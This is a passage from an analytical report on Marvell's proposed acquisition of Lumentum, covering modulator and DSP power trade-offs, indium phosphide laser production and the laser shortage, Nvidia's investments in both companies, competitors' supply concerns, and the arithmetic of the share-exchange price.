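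Engineers could instead use only the middle half of the voltage range, where the curve is nearly straight. Evenly spaced voltages then give levels of 0.15, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.85, and the DSP has little to correct. Because power rises with the square of the voltage, the driver also delivers a quarter as much power to the modulator. However, the smallest gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.22 of the laser's light, so the laser has to be about 50% brighter to give the receiver the same margin. Which design uses less power overall depends on how efficient Marvell's driver and Lumentum's laser are.

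A faster modulator also reduces how much the DSP must boost the signal's high frequencies. A signal with 225 billion symbols a second contains important frequencies up to about 112 gigahertz. Suppose a slow modulator's response falls to 71% of its full strength at 60 gigahertz and a fast one's at 110, and both responses fall off like a first-order filter's. At 112 gigahertz, the slow modulator passes 47% of the signal's strength and the fast one 70%, so the DSP must boost the highest frequencies by a factor of 2.1 for the slow modulator but only 1.4 for the fast one. Boosting them at the receiver also boosts the noise.

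The DSP makes this correction with a filter, which multiplies several neighbouring samples of the signal by different weights and adds the results. If correcting for the slow modulator takes ten more samples in the filter, the DSP has to do 2.25 trillion more multiplications a second on each lane. Assuming each multiplication uses 0.05 picojoules, this adds 0.9 watts to the power consumption of an eight-lane, 3.2-terabit module.

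That comes to 0.28 picojoules per bit, about 2% or less of the 13.5 to 21 picojoules that a complete plug-in link uses by the earlier estimates. On these assumptions, a better modulator saves little energy while the DSP stays in the link. Removing the DSP saves far more, about 26% to 38% by the same estimates, but it only works if the remaining parts match closely, so co-design could help most there.

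Marvell has also achieved large power savings without changing the laser. Its Ara DSP, made with a newer chip process, cuts a module's power use by more than 20%, according to bepresearch in *The Quiet Architect*, an investment newsletter. Marvell and Lumentum have not given a comparable figure for the savings from joint design.

### The two joint demonstrations

In April 2025, Marvell and Lumentum demonstrated an indium phosphide transmitter that ran at 450 gigabits a second, enough for each lane to carry 400 gigabits of useful data plus error correction. Lumentum presented the result as a step towards 3.2-terabit transceivers, which would need eight such lanes.

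Lumentum also claimed that the transmitter went beyond what silicon photonics could offer, but its announcement gave no figures for power use, error rate or fibre length. The transmitter's speed alone does not prove the claim, because researchers have since reported 400 gigabits a second from a silicon microring, though they needed six signal levels, which leave less room for noise. Indium phosphide seems to have an advantage at these speeds, but the advantage may not last.

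The second demonstration, at OFC in Los Angeles in March 2026, was a rack-level system built around Lumentum's R300 optical circuit switch. Marvell (2026) connected three of its products through the switch:

- its Ara DSP, which handles 1.6 terabits a second with four-level signalling
- its Aquila DSP, which handles the same rate with a simplified form of coherent signalling
- its COLORZ 800, a complete 800-gigabit module for links between data centres

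Marvell's monitoring software tracked the connections. Both companies said that the set-up reduced delay and power use, but they published no measurements of either.

An optical circuit switch poses a design problem because it dims the light without restoring it. A switch like Google's could use up a third to a half of the loss that common standards allow for a whole link, leaving the DSP at the far end with a weaker signal. Marvell and Lumentum could improve the link by designing the switch and the DSP for each other. But the demonstration showed only that existing products work together, and customers can get that from two separate companies.

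### What ownership could add

A merger could make the two companies more willing to share information and design parts for each other. Lumentum sells lasers to Marvell's competitors, and Marvell sells DSPs to Lumentum's, so each has reason to keep unreleased designs and detailed factory data from the other. Developing a laser that suits only one company's chip is also risky, because that company could later demand a lower price.

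Partners may also disagree about where to spend money. In the modulator example, the best link overall might need a more expensive laser and a cheaper driver. Two suppliers would have to negotiate over who gains from that, whereas a single owner could choose the design with the lower total cost. Long contracts can solve some of these problems, but they are hard to write when nobody knows what the parts will look like in three years.

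Hurlston told analysts that Lumentum had considered staying independent and buying other companies before it chose Marvell. He thought a larger company was needed because integrated optics was becoming more technically difficult. He presented Lumentum's new $5 billion order as proof that the merger made sense. The order is good evidence that customers want near-packaged and co-packaged optics, but Lumentum won it on its own.

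A company can bring co-packaged optics to market without owning a laser factory. Broadcom makes switch chips, DSPs and lasers, according to Semiconductor Today, but Nvidia buys its lasers from suppliers that include Lumentum. Lambda's large installation in Quebec runs on Nvidia's co-packaged switches. Marvell might not be able to copy Nvidia's approach, because Nvidia has more power over its suppliers than Marvell does.

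Murphy's favourite precedent, the Inphi acquisition, also has limits. According to 金融界, he told analysts that the Inphi business is on course to have grown more than tenfold since that deal was announced. This supports his claim that Marvell can buy at the right moment and then expand what it buys. But Inphi's DSPs went into modules with other companies' lasers, so the growth did not depend on Marvell owning both the DSPs and the lasers.

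The schedule also weakens the argument about speed. Competition law requires Marvell and Lumentum to operate as separate businesses until the deal closes, and complex chips then take years to design and test. When Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI in December 2025, Matsumoto thought Celestial AI's technology would come too late for Amazon's next AI processor, Trainium4, and perhaps even for Trainium5. If the Lumentum deal closes in the first half of 2028, as the companies expected in their joint statement, and a new design takes two years from start to volume production, the first products the merged company designed from scratch would arrive in 2030. The optical scale-up systems that Murphy expects in 2027 would have to use parts the two companies developed separately or as partners.

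### Celestial AI and Polariton

Marvell had already bought two companies that develop ways to put data onto light. The larger was Celestial AI, for which Marvell agreed to pay $3.25 billion up front, made up of $1 billion in cash and about 27.2 million Marvell shares then worth $2.25 billion.

Celestial's former owners can earn up to 27.2 million more shares, depending on Celestial's total revenue by the end of Marvell's fiscal 2029, around January 2029. They receive a third of these shares if revenue reaches $500 million, and all of them if it exceeds $2 billion. At early December's price of about $146 a share, all the shares would be worth roughly $4 billion.

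Marvell's forecast suggests it will make the smaller payment. When it completed the purchase of Celestial in February 2026, Marvell expected Celestial's revenue to reach an annual rate of $500 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2028 and $1 billion a year later. If revenue rises steadily over that year, Celestial's total revenue by the deadline will be a little under $1 billion. The purchase also adds about $50 million a year to Marvell's operating costs.

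Celestial's main product, Photonic Fabric, is a set of optical links for scale-up networks. Its first chiplet should carry 16 terabits a second, ten times as much as a 1.6-terabit port in a scale-out network. Most co-packaged optics connect at the edge of a processor, where they take up space that memory could use. Marvell says Celestial's parts can instead stack vertically with the processor and connect directly into it, which would leave more of the edge for memory.

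The area next to a processor is very hot, which is a serious problem for silicon microrings. Celestial instead uses modulators that absorb light, and Marvell says they remain stable next to processors that draw several kilowatts. If they prove that stable in service, they would have an advantage over ring-based designs.

In April 2026, Marvell bought Polariton, a Swiss company that makes plasmonic modulators (Marvell, 2026). These squeeze light into a tiny gap between pieces of metal, where it travels as a combined wave of light and moving electrons. Because the light is so concentrated, a voltage can change it within a few micrometres, and such a small device can switch very fast. Marvell plans to combine the modulators with silicon photonics, mainly for coherent links between data centres, and aims to build modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second or more.

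Lumentum's lasers fit well with both Celestial's chiplets and Polariton's modulators. Silicon photonics needs a light source made from another material, so Marvell would need more lasers as it sold more Celestial chiplets. Polariton's devices may need especially strong lasers, because the metal in the modulators absorbs some of the light.

The Polariton and Celestial technologies fit less well with Lumentum's other products. Polariton's modulators would compete with Lumentum's indium phosphide ones in fast coherent modules, which Marvell and Lumentum both already sell. Within a chip package, Lumentum's VCSELs could compete with Celestial's approach for the shortest links, because they can produce a data signal without a separate modulator. Murphy told analysts that part of the later growth in scale-in would come from tiny VCSELs packaged with electronic chips. VCSELs are usually made of gallium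 arsenide, so Lumentum's indium phosphide factories would not be the main asset there.

Marvell described the Polariton purchase as part of a policy of investing in several technologies at once. That is sensible while nobody knows which will succeed, and the combined company could match each modulator to the distance it suits. But it would also have to pay for several competing development programmes or cancel some of them. Marvell showed its own co-packaged optics platform in 2025, before it bought either company, so engineers would have another design to reconcile.

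### Customers who want to mix suppliers

On the November call, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur, whose bank is also advising Marvell on the deal, raised the main commercial objection. He estimated that Marvell has more than 70% of the market for optical DSPs. Many of its customers build transceivers, as Lumentum does. Sur asked whether these customers would give their orders to other DSP makers if Marvell started competing with them. Liu (2026) raised the same concern two days later in *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028*.

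Murphy replied that Marvell already sells its own coherent modules while supplying coherent DSPs to other module makers, and that this policy would not change. The test with Lumentum and Coherent supports his point, since both companies built their modules around Marvell's chip even though they competed with Marvell. But those modules were for links between data centres. Sur's concern applies most strongly to the transceivers used inside data centres. Marvell has mainly supplied chips for these, but after the deal it would also own Cloud Light.

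Hurlston said that Lumentum sells lasers to almost all of its competitors, and that several module makers had expressed support for the merger that day. Lumentum has owned Cloud Light, a transceiver maker, since 2023, so rivals have evidently been willing to buy lasers from a company that competes with them. However, lasers are scarce now, and buyers may accept a supplier they would leave if they had a choice. Hurlston did not name the module makers, and their early support doesn't commit them to future orders.

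The merged company would also have more ways to put pressure on rivals than either has now. It could sell DSPs and lasers only as a bundle, TrendForce warns, or supply its own module business first. Large data-centre operators might still welcome the merger, which TrendForce expects to give them and Nvidia an alternative to Broadcom for complete electrical and optical systems.

In its account of the three-company test, Marvell credited common standards and multiple vendors with speeding up innovation and reducing the risk that customers become locked in to one supplier. Co-design could reduce these benefits, because a laser and a chip tuned for each other are harder to replace separately. The combined company could keep selling standard parts for plug-in transceivers to everyone, but that is harder with co-packaged optics, where the technical argument for the merger is strongest.

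## Laser supply, Nvidia's investments and the competition

Another, more immediate reason for Marvell to buy Lumentum is that high-speed lasers are hard to get. Hsiao counts indium phosphide lasers among the scarcest parts in AI data-centre networks. In their statement in Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*, the companies list a plan to "strengthen strategic supply" among the benefits. Owning the factories would let Marvell decide who gets Lumentum's future lasers, apart from those already promised to customers such as Nvidia.

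### How manufacturers make the lasers

A laser for a fibre link begins as a crystal. Specialist suppliers melt indium phosphide under high pressure, which stops the phosphorus from boiling away, and cool it slowly so that it solidifies as a single crystal. They slice the crystal into thin discs, called substrates or wafers, and polish them. Laser makers such as Lumentum buy the discs and turn each one into thousands of lasers, roughly as follows:

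1. They put the wafer in a reactor, where hot gases deposit crystal layers on it, some only a few nanometres thick. Pure indium phosphide would emit the wrong wavelength. Its bandgap, which sets the energy of the light, is about 1.34 electronvolts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (2026). Dividing 1,240 by that figure gives the wavelength, 925 nanometres, but many data-centre links use 1,310. Manufacturers therefore mix other elements, such as gallium and arsenic, into the light-emitting layers to bring the bandgap down to 0.95.
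2. They etch a grating that reflects only the wavelength they want. Its ridges repeat every half wavelength, as measured inside the crystal. With a typical refractive index of 3.2, that is 1,310 ÷ (2 × 3.2), or about 205 nanometres. An error of one nanometre in the spacing would shift the laser's wavelength by about six. The wafer then goes back into the reactor for more layers to cover the grating.
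3. For an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines a laser and a modulator on one chip, they usually remove some of the light-emitting layers and grow slightly different ones in their place.
4. They etch a narrow channel to guide the light, add metal contacts and grind the wafer thinner.
5. They split the wafer into bars along the natural planes of the crystal, coat the ends of the bars and divide them into chips. Most of these lasers emit light from the edge, so the factory can test them fully only now, after paying for nearly all the work.
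6. They measure each chip's brightness and wavelength, often at several temperatures, and run it hot to find the ones that would fail early.

Lumentum sells three main kinds of laser for links inside AI data centres. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has its own modulator, so an eight-lane transceiver normally needs eight of them. A continuous-wave laser supplies a steady beam to a silicon photonics chip, which can split it among several lanes. Ultra-high-power lasers do the same job for co-packaged optics, and Tom's Hardware describes these as harder to build than EMLs. Nvidia claims its co-packaged switches need a quarter as many lasers as plug-in transceivers, so the industry may need fewer but more powerful lasers per port.

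### Why output rises slowly

Indium phosphide is brittle, and large crystals of it are difficult to grow without defects. The industry is only now moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, a change that silicon manufacturers completed in the 1980s. The 300-millimetre wafers used for advanced silicon chips have more than 15 times the area of a 3-inch wafer.

Jim Anderson, chief executive of Coherent, Lumentum's main rival in lasers, told investors that the company gets more than four times as many devices from its 6-inch wafer line as from its 3-inch line, at less than half the cost, and that a larger share of them work. But a factory has to adjust its reactors and etching tools to keep the layers uniform across a larger wafer.

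Small faults add up because the process has so many steps. If a laser must pass through 20 critical steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, 67% of the lasers will work. Raising each step to 99% brings that to 82%, or 22% more working lasers from the same wafers. These percentages are only an illustration, since manufacturers rarely publish their yields, but they show why experience is so valuable in this business.

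Few companies make the substrates. The main ones are Sumitomo Electric and JX Advanced Metals in Japan, and AXT, a US company that manufactures in China through its subsidiary Tongmei. Tongmei could not resume shipments abroad until it received Chinese export permits in June and August 2025. China produced about 69% of the world's refined indium in 2025. Its exports of the unworked metal fell 72% in the year to September 2025, after the government introduced export controls.

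The price of indium matters little, because a 3-inch wafer 0.6 millimetres thick contains about 10 grams of it, worth roughly $4 at the 2025 US price of $390 a kilogram. A refused export permit would do far more damage than a doubling of that price.

Lumentum seems to have dealt with the substrate problem for now. According to Korean-language notes on a talk by Hurlston, *J.P. Morgan 54th TMT Conference · Fireside Chat*, the company has secured substrates through long-term contracts, though he called supply "tighter than I'd like to see". The notes list shortages of reactors, etching tools and equipment for the final stages of production as the remaining bottlenecks. More spending alone can't remove these bottlenecks quickly, because new factories need the same machines.

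Manufacturers can't sell lasers from a new production line straight away. They commonly run samples at high temperature for 2,000 to 5,000 hours, or about three to seven months, to estimate how long the lasers will last. Transceiver makers and data-centre operators then do their own tests, because a laser design that wears out early could fail in thousands of links at about the same time.

### Lumentum's factories and orders

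TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) ranks Lumentum as the leading supplier of indium phosphide lasers, especially EMLs. Hurlston says Lumentum has five indium phosphide factories, but the one in Greensboro, North Carolina, has not yet made a laser from the material. Zacks, an investment research firm, names three of the others: Sagamihara and Takao in Japan, and Caswell in England.

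Lumentum has raised its EML output eightfold since fiscal 2023, according to Reportify's *Lumentum Touts AI Optics Boom*, and plans to make 50% more indium phosphide devices in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Zacks gives a target of 40% more wafers. Both figures can be right if Lumentum also gets about 7% more working devices from each wafer.

Demand has grown faster still. In March 2026, Lumentum said it was shipping 25% to 30% less than customers wanted. In May, Hurlston put the gap for EMLs at "somewhere greater than 30%". In July, he told a conference in Paris that telecoms customers used to order lasers in the hundreds, whereas Nvidia and the hyperscalers want hundreds of millions. TrendForce's *InP Shortage Emerges as AI Optical Interconnect Bottleneck* (2026) reports that he also called the shortage worse than the one in memory chips. That comparison is bold, because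 contract prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose by at least 90% in the first quarter of 2026.

People describe the gap as a percentage of either demand or supply, and the two are easy to confuse. If Lumentum ships 30% less than customers want, demand is 43% above supply. TechInsights instead estimates that demand was about 30% above Lumentum's capacity in 2025, which means that shipments fell about 23% short of demand.

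Hurlston benefits if investors believe the shortage will last, but Lumentum's results support his claim that there is one now. In the quarter to 27 June 2026, the company shipped a record number of EMLs and still raised some prices. Its non-GAAP gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs, by the company's own measure) rose to 50.4% from 37.8% a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. Better use of the factories and a more profitable mix of products also contributed to the increase.

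The shortage extends to pump lasers, which power the amplifiers on long fibre routes. Lumentum sold 80% more of them than a year earlier and had effectively sold out. It plans to quadruple shipments over several quarters, according to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*, a Chinese report of the company's August call with analysts. Many pump lasers use gallium arsenide, so more indium phosphide capacity would not fully solve the pump laser shortage.

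#### How firm the orders are

Customers who expect a supplier to ration them often order more than they need, or place the same order with two suppliers. Many did so in the telecoms boom that made JDS Uniphase, Lumentum's former parent, valuable. The stated shortfall may therefore exaggerate real demand.

Contracts that commit the buyer are better evidence, and Lumentum has several. Nvidia has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of products, and another multi-year agreement, also worth billions, covers optical circuit switches. The order announced on the day of the merger should bring in more than $5 billion. Some pump-laser customers are also helping to pay for new capacity. These sums can't be added together, because the Nvidia commitment could include some of the same products as the later order.

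Orders for co-packaged optics will take time to turn into large sales. In August, Lumentum expected demand for its ultra-high-power laser chips to start rising in the second half of 2027 and its leading customer to deploy them at scale in 2028.

Hurlston's longer forecast is much less certain. According to the Korean notes, he expects the world's indium phosphide capacity to grow two to four times in three years, while optical links inside racks could add ten times today's scale-out demand. The added demand depends on how soon operators replace copper in scale-up networks. He also believes silicon photonics will be too noisy for 3.2-terabit transceivers, and that manufacturers will therefore go back to EMLs and need more lasers per module. The laboratory results with silicon microrings cast some doubt on this.

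#### When the shortage could end

LightCounting, an optical industry research firm, agreed in April 2026 that demand for transceivers was about 30% above supply, but expected the shortages to end by the end of the year. Coherent's progress makes an early end more plausible. Anderson expected Coherent to double its internal capacity by the end of June 2026, a quarter ahead of plan, and to more than double it again by the end of 2027.

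Lumentum's own large expansion will come later. In spring 2026, Lumentum announced that it had bought the Greensboro plant from Qorvo, which made gallium arsenide radio chips there. *Lumentum to fabricate InP lasers at refurbished US fab* (2026) reports a price of $18 million, but Lumentum plans to spend hundreds of millions more over several years. The 240,000-square-foot site will make continuous-wave and ultra-high-power lasers on 6-inch wafers, and Lumentum says the project will preserve or create more than 400 jobs. It expects production to start rising in mid-2028.

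The companies said in a joint statement that they planned to complete the merger in the first half of 2028, and Marvell has since aimed for an earlier date. Marvell would therefore probably take over the Greensboro plant before it produces lasers in volume. By then the shortage may have eased. Marvell would still own a valuable supply of lasers, but it would also risk having too much capacity, a risk it avoids today by leaving manufacturing to others.

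### Nvidia's stakes in both companies

Nvidia tried to secure lasers by contract. On 2 March 2026, it announced that it would invest $2 billion in Lumentum, commit to buying billions of dollars' worth of products and receive rights to future capacity for advanced laser parts (Nvidia, 2026). It made a parallel $2 billion deal with Coherent the same day. Both agreements are non-exclusive, so Lumentum and Coherent can also supply other customers. Hurlston later doubted that the two companies together could meet the demand from Nvidia and others.

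Four weeks later, Nvidia invested another $2 billion in Marvell. The table lists the terms from Lumentum's *Form 8-K* (2026) and Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), which US companies file to report important events. The last two rows use the merger's exchange ratio and Marvell's share price of about $146 in early December.

| | Lumentum | Marvell |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Convertible preferred shares | 2,876,415 at $695.31 | 2,000,000 at $1,000 |
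| Ordinary shares after conversion | 2,876,415 | Up to 21,778,000, at about $91.84 each |
| Voting rights | On everything except the election of directors | The same |
| Marvell shares after the merger | About 12.9 million | About 21.8 million |
| Value at $146 | $1.9 billion | $3.2 billion |

Marvell and Nvidia described a partnership around NVLink Fusion, which lets customers connect their own processors through Nvidia's scale-up links (Marvell, 2026). Marvell will provide custom processors and compatible networking, and the companies will collaborate on silicon photonics. Marvell mentioned no purchase commitment by Nvidia in its filing.

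Nvidia had a reason to invest in Marvell even though Marvell helps hyperscalers design chips that replace Nvidia's. If those chips connect through NVLink, Nvidia still earns money from the system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell*.

#### What the merger would change for Nvidia

The terms of Nvidia's Lumentum shares treat a merger like the winding-up of the company unless Lumentum's shareholders keep at least half of the votes in the combined business. They would have about a third in this deal, so the clause should apply. It entitles Nvidia to the same payment per share as ordinary shareholders, as though it had already converted its shares. Nvidia can veto changes that would harm the rights of its own shares, but it has no general veto over a merger.

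Nvidia would end up with about 34.7 million Marvell shares, roughly 2.5% of the combined company. At $146 a share, they would be worth $5.1 billion, compared with the $4 billion Nvidia invested. All of that gain comes from the Marvell investment, because Nvidia paid $695.31 for each Lumentum share, which would be exchanged for 4.5 Marvell shares now worth about $657.

Nvidia can vote on the merger at both companies. Marvell's *8-K* (2026) on its June annual meeting confirms that preferred shares vote as though converted to common stock. But Nvidia could not block the deal alone, because it holds only 2% to 3% of each company.

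The supply contract probably matters more to Nvidia than the shares. A supplier's contracts normally continue after it is acquired, unless a clause lets the customer leave or change the terms. Lumentum's March filing includes the terms of the preferred shares but not the supply contract, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Nvidia has such a right.

Nvidia gains as a shareholder if the combined company does well, but it would depend for lasers on a company that sells competing switches and helps customers design alternatives to Nvidia's processors. Its contract with Coherent gives it some protection. Nvidia could also gain an alternative to Broadcom.

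### Competitors' access to lasers

Smaller customers are more exposed than Nvidia. Lumentum had to ration lasers in 2025 and gave priority to its key accounts. After the merger, Marvell would decide which customers got lasers first, including some that compete with it.

To see the conflict of interest, suppose the combined company has eight spare EMLs, enough for one 1.6-terabit transceiver. If it sells them to a module maker that uses Marvell's DSP, it profits from the lasers and the DSP. If the module maker uses Broadcom's DSP, the combined company profits only from the lasers. If it puts the lasers into a Cloud Light transceiver with a Marvell DSP, it can profit from the lasers, the DSP and the finished module.

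During a shortage, Marvell could sell every laser it makes, so favouring its own modules and DSP customers would cost it little. When lasers are plentiful, a buyer that Marvell turns away could go to Coherent, and Marvell would lose the sale. The risk to competitors depends heavily on whether the shortage lasts until the merger closes.

Chinese module makers have the most to lose from the merger. According to TrendForce, cited by Semiconductor Today, they are among the leading suppliers of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit transceivers and rely heavily on both Marvell's DSPs and lasers from companies such as Lumentum. TrendForce warns that they could be at a substantial disadvantage if the merged company restricted their access to these parts.

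Marvell also has a good reason to keep supplying module makers with lasers, because it sells most of the DSPs they use. A module maker that can't get lasers can't use DSPs either, so Marvell would often lose a DSP sale by withholding lasers. Liu points out that rival DSP makers have until the deal closes to win over Marvell's customers.

These incentives make a complete cut-off unlikely. Quieter favouritism is more plausible, such as slower deliveries to companies that use Broadcom's DSPs, or better prices for those that buy both parts from Marvell. Outsiders would find such favouritism hard to prove while supplies are short. Part of the conflict already exists, because Lumentum uses some of its own continuous-wave lasers in Cloud Light's new 1.6-terabit transceivers while other buyers wait.

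Competitors may also worry about revealing their plans to Marvell, because customers that order lasers have to disclose how many they need, when they need them and often what they are for. Marvell could promise to keep this information from its own product teams, and regulators could make fair supply a condition of approval.

Nvidia, Broadcom and Coherent do not appear to have taken a public position on the merger. Nvidia came closest before the merger, when Debora Shoquist, its head of operations, welcomed Lumentum's expansion in the Greensboro announcement because it "strengthens supply continuity". The only reported support from module makers was relayed by Hurlston on the November call.

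### The main rivals

Broadcom comes closest to matching the combined company's range of products. The table shows what each company or group sells or buys.

| Company | Lasers | DSPs | Switch chips | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell with Lumentum | Sells | Sells | Sells | Sells |
| Broadcom | Sells | Sells | Sells | Mainly co-packaged optics |
| Nvidia | Buys | Not a major seller | Makes for its own switches | Sells under its own brand |
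| Coherent | Sells | Mostly buys | None | Sells |
| Chinese module makers, such as InnoLight and Eoptolink | Mostly buy | Buy | None | Sell |

A module maker that wanted to avoid Marvell would struggle to find a large laser supplier with no competing interests. Coherent makes transceivers itself, and Broadcom would probably like to sell its DSPs along with its lasers. Mitsubishi Electric and Sumitomo Electric in Japan also make EMLs, but Lumentum and Coherent together make most of the world's high-speed lasers for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware.

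Coherent is larger than Lumentum but has been growing more slowly. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 21% to $1.8 billion, while Lumentum's rose 90% to $808 million. Coherent has orders stretching into 2028, and its early move to 6-inch wafers could help it take customers who don't want to depend on Marvell.

Marvell's rivals in DSPs include Broadcom and two smaller US companies, Credo and MaxLinear. Broadcom is also ahead in custom AI chips. The research firm Counterpoint expects Broadcom to have 60% of the market for designing them in 2027, although Marvell should double its shipments between 2024 and 2027.

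Other companies have brought chips and optics together. Nokia got an indium phosphide factory and a DSP team when it bought Infinera in 2025, though mainly for links between data centres. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI processors, bought the photonic chip developer Enosemi the same year, as Move the Needle notes.

TrendForce estimates that Marvell will rank fourth and Lumentum eighth by 2026 revenue in the market for wired communications chips. Together they would have nearly 7% of the market and rank third, behind Nvidia and Broadcom. That market is very broad, and the two companies are stronger in the parts that transceiver makers find hardest to replace, Marvell's DSPs and Lumentum's EMLs.

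## How the share exchange sets the price

Marvell is paying for Lumentum in shares, so the dollar price of the deal changes with Marvell's share price. Marvell could not realistically have paid in cash. It had $3.9 billion of cash and $5.0 billion of debt, according to *Marvell’s $115 Billion Deal Has Lost More Than a Third* (Ehsan, 2026).

### The formula and the premium

The value of the offer follows from one multiplication:

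Value per Lumentum share = 4.5 × Marvell's share price

Lumentum shareholders would receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each Lumentum share, worth $1,132 at Marvell's close of $251.65 on 28 October. Each $1 change in Marvell's share price changes the value of the offer by $4.50 per Lumentum share.

Lumentum closed at $913.95 that day, so the offer was 23.9% higher. Comparing share counts gives the same premium. With Marvell at $251.65, one Lumentum share was worth 3.632 Marvell shares (913.95 ÷ 251.65), and Marvell offered 4.5.

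The share version is closer to what the two boards agreed. If both companies' shares fall by the same percentage, the ratio of their market prices stays at 3.632 and the premium doesn't change. If only Marvell's shares fall, the premium shrinks. The offer is worth less than Lumentum's unaffected price of $913.95 (its last close before news of the talks) once Marvell trades below about $203 ($913.95 ÷ 4.5).

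Marvell's shares fell below that level before the companies announced the deal. They closed at $196.40 on Friday 30 October, which made the offer worth $884, or 3% less than Lumentum's unaffected price. Lumentum's own shares had fallen to $840.70, so the premium over that day's price was 5.1%. Companies usually measure a premium from the unaffected price, because news of talks distorts later prices. In their joint statement, Marvell and Lumentum valued the offer at $1,132, about $250 more than it was worth on the morning they published it.

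### Who pays the premium

Lumentum's shareholders would own about a third of the combined company, so they would bear about a third of the cost of their own premium. A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose the merger neither creates nor destroys any value, and divide the combined company into 100 shares. Marvell's current shareholders have 67 of them. The other 33 replace 33 ÷ 4.5 = 7.33 Lumentum shares. At the prices of 28 October, each combined share should be worth

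(67 × $251.65 + 7.33 × $913.95) ÷ 100 = about $236

Based on the two companies' market values before the news, each share of the combined company would be worth about $235, which is 6.4% less than Marvell's price at the time. Lumentum's shareholders would get 4.5 of these shares, worth about $1,060, for each share they own. Their gain would therefore be 16%, rather than the 23.9% implied by Marvell's price before the news. On a fully diluted count, about $15 billion would pass from Marvell's shareholders to Lumentum's, because Lumentum would contribute 28% of the combined market value and its shareholders would receive 33% of the company.

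Any fall in Marvell's shares beyond the 6.4% has another cause, such as doubts about the merger itself or a decline in the whole market.

### From $102.54 billion to $115 billion

The two published values of the deal differ by about $12.5 billion, nearly all of it because they are based on different share counts. One is an equity value and the other an enterprise value, but debt doesn't explain the gap, since Lumentum had more cash than debt at the end of June.

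At $1,132 a share, the $102.54 billion that Reuters reported equals 90.5 million shares. Bloomberg's market value for Lumentum on 30 October, about $76 billion, implies almost the same number. Both figures therefore seem to count only the ordinary shares that Lumentum had already issued.

Marvell will have to pay for more than Lumentum's ordinary shares. *Financial Analysis of Lumentum, August 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's filings, lists 88.6 million ordinary shares at 27 June, Nvidia's 2.9 million preferred shares and four issues of convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. Lumentum's conversion prices range from $69.54 to $187.77, so at $1,132 a share every holder would want to convert.

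Dividing each issue by its conversion price gives a total of about 9.4 million shares, worth $10.6 billion at the offer price. Lumentum has to repay the original loans, about $1.5 billion, in cash. If it pays the remaining $9.1 billion in shares, it will issue about 8 million.

The table adds these up. The stock awards row is the amount needed to reach $115 billion, not a reported figure. It comes to about 3 million shares, which is plausible for awards that staff have not yet received.

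| | Shares (millions) | Value at $1,132 a share ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares at 27 June | 88.6 | 100.3 |
| Nvidia's preferred shares | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Convertible notes, beyond the cash repayment | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Stock awards and rounding (inferred) | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Fully diluted equity value | 102.5 | 116.1 |
| Plus debt | | 1.6 |
| Minus cash and short-term investments | | 2.7 |
| Enterprise value | | 115.0 |

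By mid-August, noteholders had asked to convert $758 million of Lumentum's notes early, which uses up cash and adds ordinary shares. That probably explains why Reuters' figure implies about 2 million more ordinary shares than Lumentum had in June. The conversions should barely affect the total.

Redoing the table at the prices of 4 November lowers the enterprise value from $115 billion to about $72 billion. At the early-December value of $657 a share, it is about $66 billion. Ehsan estimates $75 billion to $77 billion at the 4 November prices, assuming that roughly $12 billion of the original $115 billion is debt that would stay the same as Marvell's shares fell. But Lumentum's debt in June was only $1.6 billion, and the value of its convertible notes falls with the value of the offer.

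Lumentum had much more debt a year earlier. During fiscal 2026 it gave noteholders about 10.7 million new shares in exchange for $1.1 billion of notes. Lumentum (2026) reported a one-time, non-cash loss of $7.8 billion because the shares were worth far more than the notes they replaced. Despite this loss, the exchanges had little effect on the merger price. Noteholders could have converted most of the notes into shares anyway, and the original terms would have given them all but 1.4 million of the new shares.

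### Where the 67% and 33% come from

Marvell would issue 4.5 shares for each of Lumentum's 102.5 million shares, or about 461 million new shares. If those make up 33% of the combined company, it would have about 1.4 billion shares in total, of which Marvell's existing shareholders would hold about 937 million on a fully diluted basis.

Marvell had issued fewer than that. Bloomberg's market value of $172.2 billion on 30 October, divided by that day's closing price, gives 877 million shares. The split therefore depends a little on what is counted:

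| What is counted | For Lumentum's shareholders (millions) | For Marvell's shareholders (millions) | Lumentum's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued ordinary shares only | 407 | 877 | 31.7% |
| The same plus Nvidia's preferred shares in both companies | 420 | 899 | 31.9% |
| Fully diluted | 461 | About 937 | 33% |

The fully diluted count raises Lumentum's part because its convertible notes and stock awards add proportionally more shares than Marvell's commitments do.

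*Marvell Rises 3% After Monday's 7% Drop* (Moadel, 2026) counts two of those commitments, Marvell's convertible preferred stock and a warrant held by a hyperscaler, as sources of dilution separate from the merger. Nvidia owns the preferred stock, which converts into up to 21.8 million ordinary shares. Without it, Lumentum's shareholders would own about 33.5% of the combined company, half a percentage point more than with it.

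A warrant gives its holder the right to buy new shares at a set price, so it dilutes other shareholders only if the market price is higher. The roughly 38 million shares left after Nvidia's have to cover the hyperscaler's warrant, staff awards and perhaps the shares that Celestial AI's former owners could still earn. Rounding in the published percentages could move that remainder by 20 million either way, so the warrant's size can't be worked out from them. The warrant probably has little effect on the split, since adding 10 million Marvell shares to the count would lower Lumentum's part only from 33.0% to 32.8%.

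Marvell can also change the split by buying back its own shares before the deal closes. Lumentum's shareholders would still receive the same number of shares, so their percentage would rise. At $146 a share, $1 billion of buybacks would add less than 0.2 percentage points.

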